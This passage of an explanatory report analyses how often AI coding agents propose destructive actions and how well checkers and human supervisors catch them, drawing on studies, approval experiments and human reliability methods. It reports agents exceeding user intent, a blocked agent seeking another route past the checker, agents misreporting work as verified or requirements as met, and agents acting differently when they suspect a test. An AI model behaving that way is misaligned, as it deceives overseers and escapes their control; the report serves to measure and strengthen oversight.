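For short periods, the last two columns nearly agree. Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is close to 1, and it would be even if the failure rate were twice as high, so it can't help anyone choose between two agents. The expected number of failures is still useful for that choice, and it remains correct when the actions are not independent.

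The formula is less reliable for predicting whether a long task will succeed, which is what people usually ask, because agents repair some mistakes and make others worse. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake, but if the agent repairs half its mistakes before they matter, the chance of failing falls to 39%.

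In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, there was evidence against the error that no agent acted on. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

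The agents did repair some mistakes. Human annotators had already marked a mistake as decisive in 88 of the runs. In 11 of these, Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure later, mostly because the agents had fixed the marked mistake and something else caused the failure.

All 95 runs failed, however, so the sample excludes every run in which the agents recovered completely, and nobody can calculate a repair rate from it. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate the runs and did not have people annotate a sample for comparison, although the step the model chose was within one step of the earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study includes almost no failures like a deleted customer database.

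Repairs matter less to the company, because an agent that realises its mistake a minute after running a deletion has still run it. The more serious problem with the formula is that destructive proposals may come in groups, which would affect how much the company can learn from its log.

### Three destructive proposals in 3,000 actions

Suppose the log covers 3,000 actions, or about fifteen weeks of work, and the engineers find three destructive proposals. The estimated rate is 3/3,000, or 0.001. But the same agent could easily have made one or six destructive proposals in that time.

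Three destructive proposals in 3,000 actions give an exact 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.0002 to 0.0029. If the true rate were at the lower end, 3,000 actions would contain three or more destructive proposals only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. Over a year, the interval corresponds to between 2 and 29 destructive proposals, so a company that plans for ten should be ready for nearly three times as many.

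If 3,000 actions included no destructive proposals, that would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). As a rule of thumb, after n actions without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 actions without a failure, or three years of the company's work, and the company would probably have changed models by then.

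Small tests can establish even less. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, recorded no successful destructive calls in 15 runs under one set of conditions, and reports an exact 95% interval of 0 to 22%. The upper end is a little higher than the rule of thumb would give because the interval allows for error on both sides. The usual formula for a standard error, when calculated from an observed rate of zero, also gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this does not establish a true probability of zero.

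Even a company with far more data may have few dangerous actions to study. When Anthropic tested the checker behind auto mode, it had 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but only 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted. Each such case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in real work and somebody to notice and label it.

### When failures come in groups

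The interval of 2 to 29 assumes that the 3,000 actions are independent, but actions in the same session share a request, a set of files and any misunderstanding the agent has. The checker can make actions more dependent, because in auto mode a blocked agent looks for another way to proceed, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that wrongly concludes that a table is obsolete might therefore propose three different ways of deleting it, and the one mistake would be logged as three destructive proposals.

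Statisticians measure how similar the actions within a session are by a correlation, which is 0 when the actions are independent and 1 when they all turn out the same way. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is destructive overall and the correlation is 0.2. If one action in a session is destructive, each of the others then has about a 1 in 5 chance of being destructive too.

To allow for this, the analyst divides the number of actions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions in a session and ρ is the correlation. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 3,000 actions count as about 1,070 independent ones. The estimate stays at 0.001, but the interval widens to roughly 0.00003 to 0.005. Over a year, that could mean between a one-in-three chance of a single destructive proposal and about fifty destructive proposals.

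The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, because three events are far too few to estimate it, but the company can check which sessions the three proposals came from. If all three came from one session, it may be more sensible to report 1 bad session in 300. Grouping also makes the table's last column too high for long periods. Ten destructive proposals a year might come from ten bad sessions or from four. With four, there would be more quiet weeks, but a supervisor would sometimes face several dangerous prompts in one afternoon.

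Tests have the same problem when researchers run each task many times. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for agents' performance on that kind of task in general was 7.3 points, because the attempts covered only 20 different tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly have reduced it. To estimate an overall rate, the company would do better to test 300 different jobs once each than 30 jobs ten times each.

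### Running the same job again

Repeating tasks can also show whether the agent always fails at certain jobs or sometimes fails at many. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Where they could, they turned off the random choice between likely continuations. Results can still vary, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they schedule the work and how busy the servers are.

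Each task's consistency score was (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts, the score is 1 if all have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if only three do. The average was low for every model. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability combined consistency, sensitivity to rewording and faults, and how well agents judged their own chances of success. It improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

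Other researchers report how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. The two rates can differ greatly even for a capable agent. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, but will succeed all three times only 51% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three attempts at each of a set of planning problems from operations research. The model solved 32.4% of the hard problems at least once and 2.9% all three times.

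But some recent results are much better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose system failures, using a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. The share of cases solved in only one or two of three attempts fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the improvement was in consistency. This conflicts with the idea that better models are only slightly more reliable, at least for this kind of work.

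How consistently an agent succeeds seems to depend a great deal on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra was consistent on tasks where the right decision was to stop. If it solved one of these tasks at least once, it solved it on all three attempts. But in one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents tested did not get a single task right three times in a row.

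*SudoBench* (2026) is closer to the company's concern because it tests whether agents stay within their permissions. In a small trial with 15 pairs of scenarios, one model gave the same result in all five runs for 80% of the pairs, and another did so for 93%. The choice of scenarios contributed more uncertainty than the variation between runs did, which is another reason to test more kinds of job.

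Most of these figures measure ordinary success, but the company is looking for something far rarer. If every job carried the same 1 in 1,000 risk, repeating a job five times would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a failure. The risk is probably uneven, though, so the company should start with the jobs that led to the three destructive proposals and run each one perhaps 20 times on a copy of the database. If the agent proposes the same deletion nearly every time, the engineers can reword or forbid that type of request. If it does so only once, they have little to fix in the request and must rely more on the barriers.

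In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only when accuracy reaches between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, but acknowledge they could be wrong. The lower end of the range seems too lenient, because the invented agent avoids destructive proposals 99.9% of the time and still makes ten a year.

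### From the test to real use

The agent's failure rate depends on the mix of jobs as well as on the agent. Suppose 80% of the company's changes are routine, of which 1 in 2,000 is destructive, and the other 20% are clean-up jobs, of which 3 in 1,000 are destructive. The overall rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the company signs up several clinics with messy old records and clean-up grows to 60% of the work, the overall rate doubles to 2 in 1,000, although the agent is no worse at either kind of job. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The company should therefore count failures separately for each kind of job, even though this splits an already small number of failures into smaller counts.

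The model may also change. After an announced upgrade, the old log describes an agent that the company no longer uses. The model's behaviour can also shift without any announcement the company would notice. *GardenBench* (2026) was made for this reason. It is a set of tests that gives the same model the same prompts every day, and a full run is cheap enough for daily use, at under $50. A daily test of that size would not detect a change in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but it could show that the model has changed and that the engineers should look at the log again.

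An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It could be more careful when it suspects that somebody is grading it, which would make the measured failure rate too low. But an agent that believes its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 often did in the AI Security Institute's replays, may do things that it would not do to people it thinks are real, which would make the measured rate too high.

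Testing with real work can reduce all three problems. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the model's reply, has the new model write one in its place, and counts the undesired behaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. It then compares the forecast with what the released model does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a check on this method in which researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from its rates of undesired behaviour in real use had to come from the test environment. In the replays, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

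The forecasts were fairly good. According to the researchers' post on the study, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the forecasts gave the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. But the direction is easier to predict than the rate itself, and a fault tree requires the rate. The researchers also describe agents that use tools as the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation.

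The company faces that hardest case, but on a small scale. Before it adopts a new model, it can take a few hundred requests from the log, restore a copy of the database as it was when each request arrived, and let the new model propose its changes there. The copy must include the outdated descriptions and leftover tables, since an agent is more likely to make a destructive mistake in a messy database. At about ten actions each, these requests would give another 3,000 or so actions, so the interval would again be wide. Until the new model has built up its own log, the company would be wise to plan for the upper end of that interval.

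## Measuring what human supervisors catch

The company can use its log to count the agent's destructive proposals, but can learn little from it about the supervisor. If the checker blocks nine in ten of these proposals, the supervisor sees about one destructive change a year among nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so estimating how likely the supervisor is to miss one would take decades. Researchers can measure this faster by planting errors and counting how often people notice them. Most of their results are discouraging, for reasons that a psychologist described in the early 1980s.

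### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate. That usually includes noticing when the automation goes wrong, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention to a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Keeping a written log doesn't solve the problem, because an operator can copy down a reading without taking it in, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

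Operators also lose the knowledge they need, because people who only watch a plant gradually forget what they learned by running it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained before automation. At the company, an engineer who used to maintain the database might remember that one clinic takes real bookings on a trial account, but a successor who has only answered prompts would have no reason to know. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

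Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the supervisor assumes that a change is harmless because the checker allowed it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the supervisor sees a familiar clinic on a list of "test accounts" and approves the deletion anyway. Complacency develops more slowly, as people check less because the machine keeps being right.

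People are poor judges of their own automation bias. Stein cites cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automatic alert, although they had said they wouldn't. A company therefore can't measure its supervisors by asking them how careful they are.

Some complacency is sensible because destructive proposals are so rare. At the company, a supervisor who approved every prompt without reading it would make the correct decision about 9,999 times in 10,000. If a new model made destructive proposals a tenth as often, the supervisor would see one every ten years and have even less reason to read the prompts.

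Whether the company would then be safer depends on how careful the supervisor was before. If the supervisor used to miss half of the destructive changes and now misses 95%, the number that get through still falls by about 80%, because there are far fewer to miss. But if a careful supervisor used to miss only 1 in 20 and now stops reading altogether, twice as many get through as before.

### One dangerous command per session

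Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

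Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the checker in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker's block rate stayed the same throughout.

With so many testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure applies to real work is much less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command because they had nothing to lose. A supervisor responsible for real clinics might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas one that gets past a checker in real work may look harmless.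 Anthropic also makes the checker, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the experiment.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show how much people differ. Every tester may have had about a 14% chance of noticing the command, or 14% of them may have read every prompt and the rest none. The difference matters to a company with a single supervisor. The early and late figures also come from different people.

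Another limitation is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That low rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since a perfect supervisor would refuse only 0.1% if 1 action in 1,000 were destructive. But if the testers also refused about 3% of harmless prompts, which is a guess, then those who refused 5% of the dangerous commands late in a session could barely tell the two apart.

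The checker's 89% depends on the choice of commands too. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, the checker missed 17%. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The sample leaves out any cases that nobody noticed. The same checker missed far more in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is good advice only if they review them much more carefully than the testers did. The fault tree will use the joint results of testers and checker to set the supervisor's miss probability on commands that the checker has allowed.

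### Flagged sessions from real work

The flagged Claude Code sessions seem to support the experiment. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 for severity, which is about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

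However, the whole difference could come from how Anthropic's safety system selected these sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 10 in each caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that the flagging worked this way, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

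The users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because they were doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

### Defects that pass the tests

Silent defects are harder to find than a dangerous command shown in an approval prompt, because the finished work appears to be correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the compulsory tests, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

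In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A programmer could find the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but its code also merged classes that ran back to back. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund code, and one of 12 fixed the timetable code.

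The programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got and found that most of the programmers did check the agent's work.

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| The programmer received defective code that passed the tests. | 71 |
| The programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. | 65 |
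| The programmer checked a risk specific to the task. | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect. | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect. | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it. | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checking. The largest drop is between the second and third rows, where people reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases, a programmer had evidence of the defect on screen and did not realise what it meant. For an approval prompt, the supervisor only has to recognise the problem and refuse, so the last row matters less to the company than the one above it.

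Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but the longer time presumably includes making the repair.

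The programmers readily noticed defects that made the tests fail. For this reason, Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. The second group had six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

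The rate for ordinary work could well be lower than 39%. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so the participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a supervisor whose agent is nearly always right. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more serious work more closely.

### A better display and more confident mistakes

If people miss errors because the agent's work is tedious to read, a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. The participants worked at a large technology firm and reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

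In the first study, people used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

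For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary. People rejected 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

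The third study compared the old display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, but with only 12 people the difference is too small to mean much. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

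When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display's green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The agent's summary in the company's approval prompt has the same weakness.

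### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice affects even doctors, who have far more training in their field than most testers have in spotting dangerous commands. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of each group consulted the advice, though they were free to ignore it.

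*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Part of the gap may reflect the loss of the good advice that the comparison group had. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

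This may partly explain why another study's results seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Even the physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

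Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

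### Where supervision works

The people who caught errors usually had some basis for judgement that did not come from the AI. The experienced physicians had years of seeing patients. One of the programmers noticed that the supplied example never tested upper- and lower-case letters, made up a test that did, and found the defect. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent's process seems reasonable has no such basis.

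People also defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A programmer can test the refund code in a minute by entering two numbers. The company's supervisor would have to open the records, and perhaps telephone some clinics, to check a list of 400 accounts.

Knowing which cases need attention also helps people. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with deliberate errors. Some of the 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, although the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings would help less with an error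 that all three models missed.

At the company, these conditions vary from prompt to prompt. Anyone who reads a command to delete a live clinic's entire appointment book will think it looks wrong. But a command to delete 412 "test accounts" looks like every other clean-up, the evidence against it is in records that the prompt doesn't show, and the last few hundred prompts were harmless. A single miss probability would average over both kinds of command, so the company should estimate one for each kind and use the second for most of the commands that get past the checker.

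### Planting errors at the company

The company could measure its own supervisor as Anthropic measured the testers, by occasionally replacing the text of an approval prompt with a planted command and making sure that nothing runs. The planted commands should resemble the destructive proposals in the log and be ones that the checker allows. The company should also record how often the supervisor refuses harmless changes, because a supervisor who refuses everything would catch every planted command.

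Suppose the company plants one command a week for fifty weeks and the supervisor refuses ten. The estimated miss probability is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 90%. This is precise enough to show that the supervisor is a weak barrier, but not to track changes over the year. A drop from eight refusals in the first 25 planted commands to two in the last 25 would look steep, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

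Planting destructive prompts can also change the miss probability it is meant to measure. With one real destructive prompt a year and fifty planted ones, the supervisor sees such prompts about fifty times as often as without planting, and may start to look for them. The measured miss probability would then be lower than the probability in a year without planting. The company could reduce this effect by planting fewer prompts, but its estimate would be less precise.

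Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The company can reduce the risk that supervisors stop trusting the agent by telling them after each planted command that it was a test and not the agent's mistake.

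This feedback could also improve the supervisor's checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but recognised the defects more often. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement. Stein cites evidence that pilots learn more from experiencing deliberate automation failures in training than from warnings that failures can happen. But the benefit may wear off quickly. With one planted command a week, the supervisor would see about 200 harmless prompts between tests, and in the programming study a single correct task seemed to undo the effect of a visible failure.

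## Applying human reliability methods to the supervisor

A company can test a supervisor with planted errors only once the supervisor is at work, and getting a usable result takes most of a year. Human reliability analysis gives an estimate sooner. The analyst describes the job and its conditions, then works out a human error probability from published values. When the job is supervising an AI agent, the description is more useful than the probability.

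### Breaking the job down

The analyst first defines the human failure event, which is the failure as it will appear in the fault tree. At the invented company, this event is "the supervisor approves a destructive change that the checker has allowed".

The NRC's 2022 method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, has eight steps. The analyst writes the scenario as a story with a timeline, defines the failure event, and looks for the critical tasks, where a single failure is enough to cause the event. If the event is a supervisor failing to refuse a bad deletion, the critical tasks include finding out which records the deletion would remove and comparing them with the request. The analyst then considers which of five mental functions each task requires.

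| Function | How the supervisor could fail |
|---|---|
| Detection | The supervisor never looks at which accounts the command would delete. |
| Understanding | The supervisor sees a clinic with bookings next week but takes the bookings for test data. |
| Decisionmaking | The supervisor knows the clinic is real but approves anyway, expecting to restore it after the release. |
| Action execution | The supervisor means to refuse but clicks "approve". |
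| Interteam coordination | The supervisor asks customer support whether the clinic is active, and the answer goes to somebody else. |

The analyst estimates each failure on the assumption that the functions before it succeeded, which avoids counting one mistake twice. For example, in 36 of 71 cases in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers never got evidence of the silent defect from a targeted check, which is roughly a failure of detection. In 5 of the other 35, they had the evidence but did not recognise it, which is a failure of understanding. The combined probability of failure is 1 − (1 − 36/71)(1 − 5/35), or 0.58. Most of it comes from detection, so a company with these results should first make the evidence easier to find.

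The remaining steps are to judge the conditions, calculate the probability and examine how uncertain it is. SPAR-H, an older and simpler method, needs only a few multiplications.

### A SPAR-H estimate

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the NRC. The analyst starts with a nominal error probability of 0.001 for an action, such as pressing a button, or 0.01 for a diagnosis, which covers all the thinking that precedes an action. The analyst then rates eight performance influencing factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. The method's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, by Gertman and colleagues, gives a multiplier for each rating.

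Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to leave a factor at nominal unless they have enough information to judge it and it clearly affects performance. They also warn against counting one problem under two factors, such as treating a tight deadline as both a lack of time and a source of stress. For the company's supervisor, reasonable ratings for the diagnosis would be:

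| Factor | Rating | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 | The supervisor has to work out which of several hundred accounts are in use. |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | Nobody tells the supervisor when the checker has allowed a change under an exception. |
| Ergonomics | Poor | 10 | The prompt shows the command and the agent's summary but not the records. |
| The other five | Nominal | 1 | Nothing suggests a strong effect. |

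The multipliers come to 40, which would raise the error probability from 0.01 to 0.40. With several bad conditions, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1, so the manual has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors. If N is the nominal probability and F is the product of the multipliers, then

HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 0.40 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

The adjustment multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and the three conditions raise them to 40 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.29. The chance of clicking the wrong button adds only about 0.001 to that.

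Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the uncorrected result would exceed 1, so the estimate stays at 0.40. The choice of ratings affects the estimate much more. If the supervisor cannot look up the records, an analyst could rate the display as "missing or misleading", with a multiplier of 50, and the corrected estimate would be 0.67. Whaley and colleagues also treat long periods of monitoring as reducing a person's fitness for duty. Rating the supervisor's fitness as "degraded", with a multiplier of 5, would raise the estimate to 0.91.

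An analyst could also make the estimate far too low by rating the supervisor's available time as "expansive", which has a multiplier of 0.01. The rating seems to fit because the approval prompt stays open until somebody answers it. Combined with the three original ratings, it would reduce the estimate to 0.004. But the factor covers only the time available, and a supervisor who could spend all afternoon on a prompt may still answer it in four seconds.

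### The gap between 0.29 and 0.86

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Their miss probability of 0.86 is about three times the SPAR-H estimate, and the odds of a miss are about sixteen times as high. This comparison also understates how far off a SPAR-H estimate could be. The experiment's commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone, so an analyst rating the experiment in advance might well have rated the display as nominal and estimated a miss probability of 0.04 or less.

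Other studies also found miss rates above the estimate of 0.29. The programmers failed to resolve 61% of the silent defects, and reviewers of a web agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study accepted 46% of its wrong answers. In both studies, mistakes were far more common than they would be at the company.

The most likely explanation is that the published values describe a different job. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Most come from Swain's work on weapons assembly and nuclear plants. IDHEAS-ECA draws on a wider range of experiments, but its developers anchored the values in operational data from nuclear plants where they could, and filled gaps with interpolation and engineering judgement (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *The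 NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*). Even its lowest error probabilities assume that colleagues check the work.

A nuclear operator has months of training, much of it in a simulator. When something goes wrong, an alarm usually sounds and a written procedure explains what to do. The analyst mostly estimates whether people who know they have a problem will deal with it correctly. The company's supervisor has no alarm, and a destructive change arrives in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones, so the main difficulty is noticing that something might be wrong.

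Whaley and colleagues expect most estimates of error probability for operators responding to an accident to fall between 0.0001 and 0.1, and they worry mainly about estimates that are too low. They suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for a single error. One of their reasons is that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an error probability that low would have to include the chance that the operator dies. An analyst used to this range might think 0.29 is already pessimistic.

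The gap between 0.29 and 0.86 matters for planning, even though the testers' 0.86 isn't the company's true miss probability either. If one destructive change a year reaches the supervisor, one gets through about every three and a half years at a miss probability of 0.29, and about every fourteen months at 0.86.

### Running out of time

IDHEAS-ECA treats lack of time separately from mistakes. If Pc is the probability of making a mistake when there is enough time, and Pt is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, then

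HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

To find Pc, the analyst first calculates the probability of each mental failure. Three factors set its base value: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is, and how complex the task is. Each of the other 17 factors has a weight, and the analyst multiplies the base value by 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …, so the effects add instead of multiplying. Weights of 2, 2 and 10 would multiply the base value by 12, whereas the same multipliers in SPAR-H would give a factor of 40 before the correction.

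The analyst can also divide the result by a recovery factor if the person is likely to notice and undo the mistake. NRC allows this only if the mistake can be undone, something reveals it, somebody is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains. After the company's supervisor approves a bad deletion, the backup may make it possible to restore the data, but nothing signals the loss and nobody is responsible for looking for it. The analyst should therefore give no credit for recovery. The backup also appears separately in the fault tree, so crediting it here would count it twice.

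To calculate Pt, the chance of running out of time, the analyst estimates a range for both the time needed and the time available. In NRC's worked example, half of the crews finish a task within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and is below 35 in 95% of cases. Pt is about 0.003 if both times follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. It is 0.025 with a different curve for the time available, and 0.00013 if the analyst assumes that exactly 30 minutes are available. The result depends heavily on the rare cases in which a slow crew has unusually little time, which are the cases analysts know least about.

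At the company, an approval prompt and a halt are opposite extremes for Pt. The agent waits for an answer to the prompt, so Pt is practically zero and the error probability comes from Pc. A supervisor rushing to meet a deadline is more likely to make a mistake, but the NRC counts time pressure under Pc.

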